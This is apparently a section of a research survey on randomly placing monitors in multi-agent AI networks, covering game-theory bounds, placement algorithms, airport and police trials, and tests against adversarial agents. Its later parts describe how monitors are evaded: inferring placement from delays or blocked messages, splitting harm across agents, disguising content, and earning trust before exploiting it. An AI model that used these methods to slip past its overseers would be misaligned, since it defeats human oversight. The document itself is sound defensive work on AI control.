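Lin and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game the overseer can publish the odds without doing worse than if the adversary chose at the same time. In other games, committing to known odds can even help. *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*, by Tsai, Yin and colleagues, gives an example in which a player earns 2 in the only equilibrium without randomness, but 3.5 by committing to choose between two options with equal probability, because this changes the other player's best reply. For an overseer, committing to known odds could deter attacks. If an adversary gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 2 when caught, a 50% chance of detection makes the average result −0.5, so a rational adversary who knows the odds won't attack.

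### The smallest cut sets the limit

The coin toss is one case of a general result. Let k be the number of channels in the smallest cut, the smallest set of channels that touches every route. Suppose the overseer has b perfect monitors, with b no larger than k, and the adversary knows the odds but not the draw. The highest share of attacks that the overseer can guarantee to catch, on average, is

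b / k.

Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, analysed the game between one inspector and one evader. Tsai and colleagues proved the result for several checkpoints in a study of police patrols on the Seoul subway. The proof has two halves, one for each player.

1. The overseer draws b of the k channels in the cut, with every set of b channels equally likely. Each channel in the cut then has a monitor with probability b/k. Every route uses at least one of these channels, so the chance of catching an attack is at least b/k on every route.
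2. The network has k routes that share no channel, because the largest number of such routes equals the size of the smallest cut. The adversary picks one of them at random. Each monitor can be on at most one of these routes, so b monitors cover at most b of them, and the chance of catching the attack is at most b/k.

Secrecy matters most when the overseer has almost enough monitors to cover the network's smallest cut. If that cut has ten channels, nine visible monitors catch nothing, since the adversary can always find an open route, but nine in secret positions catch 90% of attempts. With ten monitors, the overseer can cover the whole cut and no longer needs secrecy.

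Real monitors miss some attacks. If each one catches a share d of the harmful messages it reads, the guaranteed probability of catching an attack falls from b/k to d × b/k. The overseer's draw still puts a monitor on any route with probability at least b/k, and that monitor catches the attack with probability d. The overseer can't guarantee more, because the adversary can still spread attacks evenly over k separate routes, so each monitor catches at most d/k of the attacks. In the six-agent network, replacing a perfect monitor with one that catches 80% of harmful messages lowers the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.4.

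If a monitor works better on some channels than on others, the overseer should place it more often where it works worse. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages from Reviewer to Release, but only 60% from Planner to Release. If the overseer monitored each channel half the time, the adversary would go through Planner and the overseer would catch 30% of its harmful messages. Putting the monitor on Planner → Release 60% of the time raises this to 36%, whichever channel the adversary uses (0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.9).

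Some monitors can read several channels or agents at once. For this case, *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) uses two numbers to bound the share of attacks caught. The smallest cover, n, is the fewest monitors that can watch everything the adversary might attack. The largest packing, m, is the most targets that can be chosen so that no monitor can watch two of them. With b monitors, the share of attacks caught in equilibrium is at least b/n and at most b/m, or at most 100% if b/m is greater than 1. When the targets are routes in the six-agent network and each monitor reads one channel, n and m are both two, so one monitor catches exactly half of the attacks in equilibrium.

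The two limits can also be far apart. Suppose three agents need watching and each of three possible monitors can read a different pair of them. Covering all three agents takes two monitors, but any two agents share a possible monitor, so m is one. With a single monitor, the limits are 50% and 100%. Choosing among the three monitors with equal probability watches each agent two-thirds of the time, so the true value is 67%.

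Dahan and colleagues also show that the best odds don't depend on the number of simultaneous attacks, as long as there are fewer than m. The overseer therefore doesn't need to know the adversary's resources exactly. But every target must have some chance of being watched, because the adversary would attack any target that was never watched.

### Why the greedy algorithm breaks down

An overseer who can't keep the placement secret needs one that works even when the adversary sees it. The natural score for such a placement is its worst case, the lowest detection rate on any route. In the six-agent network, no single monitor raises this score above zero, so all seven channels tie in the first round of the greedy algorithm. But two monitors on the channels into Release raise the score to one. The score is therefore not submodular, and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

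Greedy placement can also choose badly. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, describes a case with two possible attacks and four candidate monitors. One monitor catches every instance of the first attack and none of the second, and another does the reverse. The other two are weak and each add, say, one percentage point against both attacks. Either specialist alone scores zero in the worst case, so a greedy choice of two monitors picks the weak ones and catches 2%, while the two specialists together would have caught everything.

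Krause and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score with the same number of monitors, unless P = NP. They therefore allow a few extra monitors. Their algorithm, SATURATE, works as follows:

1. Choose a target score c.
2. For each possible attack, count the placement's score only up to c, so that doing better than c against one attack can't make up for doing worse against another.
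3. Average these capped scores over all the attacks, and add monitors greedily until the average reaches c. Every attack then scores at least c.
4. If this takes too many monitors, lower c. Otherwise, raise it. Repeat until c is as high as the budget allows.

The capped average is submodular, so greedy selection works well on it. In the six-agent network with c = 1, the average is the share of routes covered. The first monitor raises it from 0 to 60%, although the worst case is still zero. The second raises it to 100%.

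For scores that are whole numbers, SATURATE matches the best worst-case score of any k monitors while using at most αk, where

α = 1 + ln(maxᵥ Σᵢ Fᵢ({v})).

Here Fᵢ({v}) is the score of a single monitor at v against attack i. No channel in the six-agent network is on more than three routes, so α is 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1. The algorithm might need up to four monitors, although two are enough in practice. Krause and colleagues allowed no extra monitors in their tests and still got good results.

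The test compared greedy placement with SATURATE on the same large water network that Leskovec and colleagues used. The adversary knew where the sensors were and chose the worst of 3,424 contaminations. Greedy placement did not improve the worst detection time at all, because that time stays at the full length of the simulation until the sensors detect every contamination. SATURATE did improve it. Greedy placement did reasonably well at limiting the number of people affected, because a few contaminations were much worse than the others and each sensor that caught one of them improved the score immediately.

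Placing monitors for the worst case may worsen average performance only slightly. When Krause and colleagues placed rain gauges to keep the largest error low, the average error was also low, while placements chosen for their average error had a much larger worst error. *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, a related paper by Krause, McMahan and colleagues, applies SATURATE to computer viruses and to sensors that fail or that an adversary has manipulated.

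If monitors are perfect and the only goal is to have one on every route, the smallest cut gives the exact answer and SATURATE is unnecessary. SATURATE is more useful when attacks differ in how much damage they do or how quickly a monitor could stop them.

### Finding the weakest route

To test a visible placement, the overseer can work out which route the adversary would choose. Lin and colleagues reduce this to a shortest-path problem. If the monitor on channel e catches a share pₑ of attacks, independently of the others, the chance of passing every monitor on a route is the product of the terms 1 − pₑ. Give each channel the length

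wₑ = −ln(1 − pₑ).

Adding lengths along a route is the same as multiplying the chances, so an attack is most likely to get through on the shortest route. Standard map-routing algorithms find this route quickly. In all 500 tests, this method found the same best reply as an exhaustive search.

Suppose the monitor on Planner → Release catches 80% of attacks, and those on Coder → Reviewer and Reviewer → Release each catch 50%. The channel from Planner to Release has a length of 1.61. The other two have a combined length of 1.39, so the adversary goes through Coder and Reviewer, where 25% of attacks get through instead of 20%. The overseer should improve one of the 50% monitors first. But if both run on the same model and always miss the same attacks, 50% of attacks on that route get through, twice the calculated rate.

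Choosing the best placement is much harder than testing one. Lin and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even with perfect monitors that all cost the same. The overseer can quickly check whether it can protect every target by finding the smallest cut. The problem becomes hard when there are several targets and too few monitors to protect them all, so the overseer has to choose which targets to cut off from the adversary.

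The paper's method, RADAR, works in the opposite direction from greedy. It starts with the strongest sensor on every edge, which exceeds the budget, then repeatedly downgrades or removes whichever sensor reduces the excess most for the least loss of protection. Once the placement fits the budget, RADAR tries upgrades and swaps to recover the lost protection. Lin and colleagues compared it with greedy on 3,500 cases in networks of four to eight nodes. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best placement, as a share of the range of possible payoffs.

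| Method | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall | Found the best placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.9% | 78.0% | 14.4% |
| Downgrades only | 8.7% | 75.5% | 23.1% |
| RADAR | 3.6% | 48.4% | 47.3% |

The greedy method stops when no single sensor improves the result, so it can miss a pair that would help together. RADAR starts with every route covered, so it can detect when removing a sensor uncovers one. But RADAR has no performance guarantee, and its largest shortfall is nearly half of the range.

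For small networks, the overseer can check every placement and needs neither method. This took 0.07 seconds on average for the largest networks in the test, which required about 57,000 calculations each. At that speed, a computer could check all 30 million ways to put ten monitors on 30 channels in under a minute.

### How the monitors move together

When the adversary knows only the probability of each placement, even finding its best reply becomes NP-hard, because that reply depends on which places have monitors at the same time as well as on how often each place has one.

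Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two stages that harm must pass through in turn, each with a left and a right branch. The overseer has two perfect monitors. In all three of the following schemes, every branch has a monitor exactly half of the time:

| Draw | Attacks caught on the adversary's best route |
|---|---|
| One coin decides whether to watch both left branches or both right branches | 50% |
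| A separate coin for each stage decides which of its branches to watch | 75% |
| One coin decides which stage to watch, and both of its branches get a monitor | 100% |

The first scheme is the one in the paper. An adversary who goes left twice or right twice gets through half the time. In the third scheme, the two monitors always form a complete cut, so the coin toss is unnecessary. An overseer should therefore draw whole placements from a list rather than decide separately whether to switch on each monitor.

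Lin and colleagues choose the odds by first solving the game for a short list of placements and routes. They then search for a new placement or route that would benefit either player, add it to the list and solve the game again. On networks small enough to check, the overseer's payoff differed from the full solution by less than 0.5% of the payoff range on average. In one case it differed by 15.7%, although the search had found no further improvement for either player. Some of that difference may come from comparing different equilibria, since the game can have several.

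### Intruders who are already inside

In Kouam and Rass's model, the intruder is already in the network, and the defender doesn't know where. The defender protects a fixed number of nodes and returns at random times to reset the defences. Between visits, the intruder tries to reach a valuable target. In their tests, the intruder makes an average of two moves between visits, so the chance of having time for n moves is (2/3)ⁿ, or 44% for two moves and 13% for five.

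The study used attack graphs from two robots and a deliberately insecure web application. One robot's graph has 16 nodes, and a single node lies on many of the routes. The best placements were the same whether the intruder saw the sensors, had only beliefs about them or knew nothing. If most routes go through one place, knowing where the sensors are helps the intruder little because there are few other routes to take.

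The web application has 33 nodes and no such bottleneck, and its best placement depended on what the intruder knew. With five sensors, the optimized placement cut the intruder's chance of success to 9%, compared with 27.5% for sensors placed along the shortest path to the target. If only the shortest path is blocked, the intruder takes a parallel one. The best placements tended to put sensors near the targets and on nodes used by several kinds of attack, such as a shared database. This supports monitoring close to Release when an overseer suspects that an agent has a wrong aim but doesn't know which one.

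Unlike Lin and colleagues, Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements, because they think organisations find randomized responses hard to carry out. They suggest misleading the intruder instead. In one of their examples, two short paths each offer an 80% chance of success and a longer one offers 35%. The defender has a single sensor. An intruder who sees it takes the open short path and succeeds 80% of the time. But an intruder who wrongly believes that the sensor is on the first short path takes the second, where the real sensor can be waiting. (The paper's own working has the intruder choose the path that it believes is better protected, which appears to be a slip, but the argument works the other way round.)

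Deception can therefore reduce the intruder's chance of success from 80% to zero, but the chance returns to 80% if the intruder recognizes the deception. Choosing between the two short paths by a secret coin toss would limit it to 40% without deceiving anyone. Moving a monitor may also be easier in an agent network with a message gateway than Kouam and Rass assume.

### How much depends on the assumptions

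How often the overseer should watch each channel depends on what the targets are worth. Suppose two agents can act on the outside world, and each has one incoming channel. An attack through the first channel would cause a loss of 9 units, and an attack through the second a loss of 3. With one perfect monitor, the overseer should watch the first channel 75% of the time and the second 25%, which makes the expected loss 2.25 units whichever channel the adversary attacks. Tsai and colleagues use linear programming to do this calculation for whole networks. Their method is exact for one monitor and approximate for more.

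If the second agent could also do 9 units of damage, the adversary would attack there, and the expected loss would be 6.75 units. An even draw would have limited it to 4.5. An overseer with only rough estimates of damage should therefore choose odds closer to even than the calculated ones. In *Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Attacks*, Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2023) instead give each possible target a probability and minimise the expected worst-case damage. In their model, every part of the system must have a monitor or be next to a part that does.

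The results hold even if the adversary is irrational, because the coin toss catches half of the attacks on every route. But the coin toss doesn't take advantage of predictable behaviour. Suppose 80% of the harm from honest errors goes through Planner → Release and the rest through Reviewer → Release. A fixed monitor on Planner → Release catches 80% of that harm, while the coin toss catches half. Even if a well-informed adversary avoids the fixed monitor completely, the monitor catches more harm overall than the coin toss, as long as adversaries cause less than 37.5% of the total.

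The assumption that the graph includes every route is more fragile. If Retrieval and Release share a folder that the graph leaves out, a monitor placed at random on one of the two known channels catches nothing sent through the folder. Adding the folder to the graph lowers the guaranteed chance of catching the adversary with one monitor from a half to a third.

Both the cut result and Lin and colleagues' model also assume that the adversary uses only one route to each target. If the adversary sends harmful content along both routes at once and the monitor blocks only the message it reads, the other copy always arrives. An alarm should therefore stop the whole task until someone has reviewed it. A perfect monitor then always catches an adversary who uses both routes.

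Lin and colleagues show that randomizing is no better than using the best fixed placement if the adversary sees the draw. A partial leak removes only some of the advantage. If the adversary learns the draw in one task out of five, the coin toss catches 40% of attacks instead of 50%.

Redrawing more often helps too. Suppose an adversary has to get harmful content through in five separate tasks and always uses the same route. If the overseer draws once for the week, all five attacks succeed half the time. With a new draw for each task, the chance that all five succeed is 1 in 32. Frequent draws also leave the adversary less time to work out where the monitors are. The overseer should make the draw outside the agents' reach, since an agent that can read the gateway's settings or logs could see the result before it sends a message.

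## How much does randomized placement help in practice?

Choosing placement by a secret coin toss catches half of the attacks in the six-agent network, as long as the adversary uses one route at a time. In their work on MESA, Li and colleagues tested randomized placement against a stronger adversary, who corrupted three channels in each run while the overseer could protect only two.

### Two channels protected, three attacked

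The test compared two adversaries, both of whom knew MESA's ranking of the channels by likely damage. One attacked the channels at the top of the ranking. The other also knew how the overseer chose which pair of channels to protect, and attacked the highest-ranked channels outside that pair. When the overseer chose the pair at random before each run, this adversary didn't know which pair had been chosen. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over a chain, a ring and a hub, each with two small models.

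| Protected pair | Adversary knows only the ranking | Adversary allows for the protected set |
|---|---|---|
| Top two, every time | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two drawn from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two drawn from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two drawn from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Top one, plus one drawn from the top three | 12.8% | 59.4% |
| Top one, plus one drawn from the top four | 10.0% | 55.3% |

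The fixed pair did best against the adversary who ignored the monitors, but gave little protection against the informed one, who succeeded up to 97% of the time. Drawing at random from the top four cut the informed adversary's average success by about ten points and raised the other adversary's success by less than four.

A pool of three was too predictable. If the informed adversary attacks the channels ranked third to fifth, as it did against the fixed pair, a pool of three can protect only the third, so the other two are always open. With a pool of four, the draw sometimes protects both the third and the fourth, and the chance that all three are open falls from a third to a sixth. Always protecting the top channel also wastes a monitor, because the adversary knows to avoid that channel. Drawing from all channels protects the most damaging one too rarely. In the hub, which has eight channels,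 that channel has a monitor only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a pool of four.

About half the attacks still succeeded under the best rule because the adversary attacked three channels and the monitors protected only two, so at least one attacked channel was always open. The rule also never monitors channels ranked below fourth. Attacks on those channels do less damage than attacks on the top ones, but in MESA's earlier test with two corrupt channels, attacks on the lowest-ranked pair still succeeded 26% of the time.

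When the overseer drew from all channels with equal odds, one adversary in the table succeeded 14.7% of the time and the other 55.0%. This gap is puzzling, because an adversary learns nothing from the equal-odds rule about which channels are protected, so both should do about equally well. The two may have differed in more than what they knew, so comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row.

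Even comparisons within a column rest on little evidence, just six pairs of network and model and three random draws. In the chain, which has only four channels, drawing from the top four is the same as drawing from all of them. The seven-point gap between those two rules must therefore come from the ring and the hub, or from chance.

The two dense networks, the hybrid and the mesh, did not need randomized placement. Because of their redundancy, the attack success rate was only about 14% in the hybrid and 7% in the mesh, even when the adversary knew the fixed placement. An overseer who can change the network may therefore reduce attacks more by adding independent sources than by randomizing the monitors.

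### What an airport can measure

Security forces have used randomized schedules for much longer than overseers of AI agents have. Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to decide when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which of its eight terminals to patrol with dogs. *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* describes how the program solves a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker and lets staff override the random schedules it produces.

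*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), by ARMOR's developers Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, lists four kinds of evidence on how well ARMOR works. In ARMOR's game model, three dog teams on its schedule scored higher than six on a schedule with equal odds everywhere. That result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts, so the developers also ran laboratory games in which people played the attacker. ARMOR's schedules beat equal odds in every version, whether the players could observe the defence perfectly or not at all.

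The other two kinds of evidence, both from the airport, are weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven checkpoint stops, but we can't infer much about ARMOR from this without knowing how many weapons got through or how many the old schedule would have found. Police officials and outside experts also praised the system. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence. Afterwards they moved checkpoints during the day, but a larger budget also let them run several at once, so a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of randomizing.

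The most important measure of ARMOR's benefit is how many attacks it deterred, if any, but nobody can count attacks that never happened. Taylor and colleagues add that switching the system on and off to compare results would be impractical at best and unethical at worst, and that the airport considered its arrest statistics too sensitive to release. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that PROTECT, a related system for port patrols, removed the patterns from patrol schedules in Boston and sent more patrols to valuable sites. These changes improved the schedule, but they don't show that attacks became less likely to succeed.

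An overseer of AI agents can measure a placement better than an airport can, because it can run test attacks on a copy of the system without endangering anyone and knows how many it ran. It can also run the same attacks under several placements, which no airport can do. The tests can show what share of attacks each placement catches, but they can't measure deterrence either.

### Two trials with a control group

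Stronger evidence comes from police checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned 223 police stations to one of three arrangements: checkpoints always at the best site, checkpoints that rotated at random among the three best sites, or no checkpoints. Where checkpoints rotated, accidents at night fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, although the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which could have been due to chance.

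Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often the police checked a fixed site, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night, while at rotating sites the number did not fall. Someone looking only at arrests might have concluded that the fixed checkpoints were stopping drunk driving. An overseer could make the same mistake when alarms from a fixed monitor become rare, because the harm may have moved elsewhere in the network instead of stopping.

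Checkpoints on one road also deterred some drunk driving on other roads. In a final round of checks on the second-best road, the police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in areas with rotating checkpoints than in areas without any. They also caught 32% fewer in areas where they had previously checked only the best road. Drivers who met a checkpoint on one road apparently expected others elsewhere. In the areas with fixed checkpoints, this effect lasted only about 39 days.

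The best way to spread monitors depends on what adversaries already believe and how fast they learn, so rotation is not always the best plan. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns. For drivers who start out with accurate beliefs about how the police run their checks, the best simulated campaign lasted only 20 days and held 90% of its checks on the favourite road.

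A second trial tested whether inspections work better when their timing is hard to predict. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) had government inspectors visit some street markets on a regular schedule, others unpredictably, and others not at all, and sent undercover shoppers to see whether sellers still had hake. Unpredictable visits cut the share of stalls offering it by 19 percentage points compared with markets without visits. Scheduled visits cut it by 6 points, which could have been chance.

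More frequent visits cut sales by only 7 points, compared with 16 for less frequent ones. The difference could be chance, but it fits the researchers' explanation that each visit taught sellers more about what inspectors overlook. In an agent network, redrawing monitor positions frequently makes them harder to learn, but each encounter with a monitor may also show an adversary what it fails to recognize.

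Both trials measured harm independently of the inspectors, through accident records and undercover purchases. For AI agents, a similar check would examine the final results of a random sample of tasks, whether or not a monitor raised an alarm. Agents may learn faster than the drivers and fish sellers, who needed days or weeks of experience, because agents that share a memory could all use what one of them learns.

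### What randomizing the place can answer

Adversaries in these studies adapted in several ways, and a random placement does not work equally well against all of them.

Randomized placement works best against adaptations that involve moving to an unwatched place, because no move is entirely safe if every place that matters has some chance of being monitored. Drivers adapted this way by changing roads, fish sellers by changing days and markets, and MESA's informed adversary by changing channels.

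It is harder to judge how much randomized placement helps against an adversary that waits. If the overseer redraws the placement for every task and the adversary can't see the draw, the adversary gains nothing by waiting for another task, because the odds of being monitored are the same. But it may wait for a change in the rules, such as the end of a test period or an audit. In Rajasthan, some drivers seem to have stopped driving drunk for a while and then started again. Against this kind of waiting, random timing with no announced end helps more than random placement.

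An adversary can also spread the harm over several agents to make each agent's part look harmless. Whether this helps the adversary depends on whether a monitor can recognize a single part. Suppose the harm has three parts on three channels, and each channel is monitored half the time, independently of the others. If any one part would raise an alarm, monitors read at least one part 87.5% of the time, so spreading the harm makes it easier to catch. If only all three together look suspicious, monitors read all of them 12.5% of the time, and even then someone has to combine what they read. The remedy for such cases is to keep full records and read those of different agents together.

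Randomizing where monitors are placed does nothing against harm that looks ordinary. To evade inspectors enforcing a ban on hake sales, Chilean sellers hid the fish behind the stall or put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points, but they reduced the share selling hake in any form by only 13 points, and that smaller drop could be due to chance. If disguise lowers a monitor's recognition rate from 80% to 20%, choosing where to monitor by coin toss catches 10% of attacks instead of 40%, and changing the odds cannot make up the difference. The overseer needs a better monitor, or one that reads more context.

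### How a placement becomes known

An adversary may learn a placement without breaking into anything. System documentation may describe it, and an agent with access to files or the web may be able to read that documentation. Delays can also reveal a monitor, because a message that waits for one arrives later than one that doesn't. When Li and colleagues put detectors on every channel, a set of runs took 3,897 seconds, compared with 1,637 when they used MESA to choose a fifth of the channels. A gateway can hide the difference by delaying all messages equally, but then every message waits as long as the slowest monitor takes.

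Blocked messages are even more revealing. MESA's detector replaced about 14% of harmless messages with a placeholder. If these errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one of ten harmless messages will be replaced, which reveals the monitor without any attack. To avoid this, the overseer can let suspicious messages through and raise a silent alarm, but only where a person or another safeguard can still stop the harm later.

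Secrecy also conflicts with outside audit. An auditor who doesn't know where the monitors are can't judge whether they cover the important routes, and the public can't judge a system whose results are secret. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Milind Tambe, who led the work on ARMOR and PROTECT, called the systems successful but said he couldn't go into detail about how they work. All of them were still in use, which shows that their users valued them but not how well they worked.

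Randomizing eases this conflict because only the draw has to stay secret. Newspapers and television covered ARMOR widely, but Taylor and colleagues argue that this did not weaken it, since the method already assumes that attackers can study the odds. Experts counted its visibility as a benefit because it may deter attacks. An overseer could publish the rule, keep each draw secret until the task is over, and then show it to auditors. Before the task, the overseer could give the auditors a cryptographic commitment to the draw, which works like a sealed envelope, to prove later that nobody changed the record.

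Some information remains sensitive. Monitoring odds of 75% and 25% for two channels suggest that the overseer thinks the first is worth three times as much as the second. Li and colleagues advise treating MESA's ranking as security-sensitive because it would help an attacker as much as a defender. The kinds of harm that a detector often misses are sensitive for the same reason. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check both and publish only the overall detection rate on test attacks.

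### Lowering trust in suspect agents

An overseer can reduce the influence of agents that perform badly instead of moving monitors. Abedini and colleagues did this against stubborn agents by giving each agent a trust score equal to the square of its accuracy on the ten test questions, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. Agents saw only the scores of those who wrote to them, and had instructions to follow the most trusted ones rather than the majority.

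The earlier results for GPT-5 mini showed that an adversary can behave well during scoring and then exploit the trust it has gained. They also showed that updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions limits the damage. The table adds four other models and gives the share of honest agents that the adversary turned from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No defence | Fixed scores, adversary does not adapt | Fixed scores, adversary adapts | Updated scores, adversary adapts |
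|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

Fixed scores cut the average from 22% to 7% against an adversary who did not adapt, but raised it to 73% against one who did, because the scores led honest agents to believe the adversary. Random updates brought the average back down only to its level without any defence. Two of the five models did better than with no defence, and three did worse.

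Abedini and colleagues also tested random updates without an initial scoring period, so an adversary has no particular period in which to behave well. This cut the success rate for four of the models but raised it for MiniMax-M2.5, from 10% to 16%. They expect this version to resist adaptive adversaries better, but they tested it only against a non-adaptive one.

Random checks work here for the same reason as random placement, because the adversary can't tell which questions count. But they need many chances to catch an adversary. If the overseer checks a fifth of the questions, an adversary who answers ten of them wrongly escapes every check about 11% of the time, while one who does so only once escapes 80% of the time. The method also needs questions with known answers that resemble the decisions an adversary wants to influence. Trust scores are therefore better suited to agents that mislead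 others repeatedly than to an agent like Release, where a single harmful deployment may be enough.
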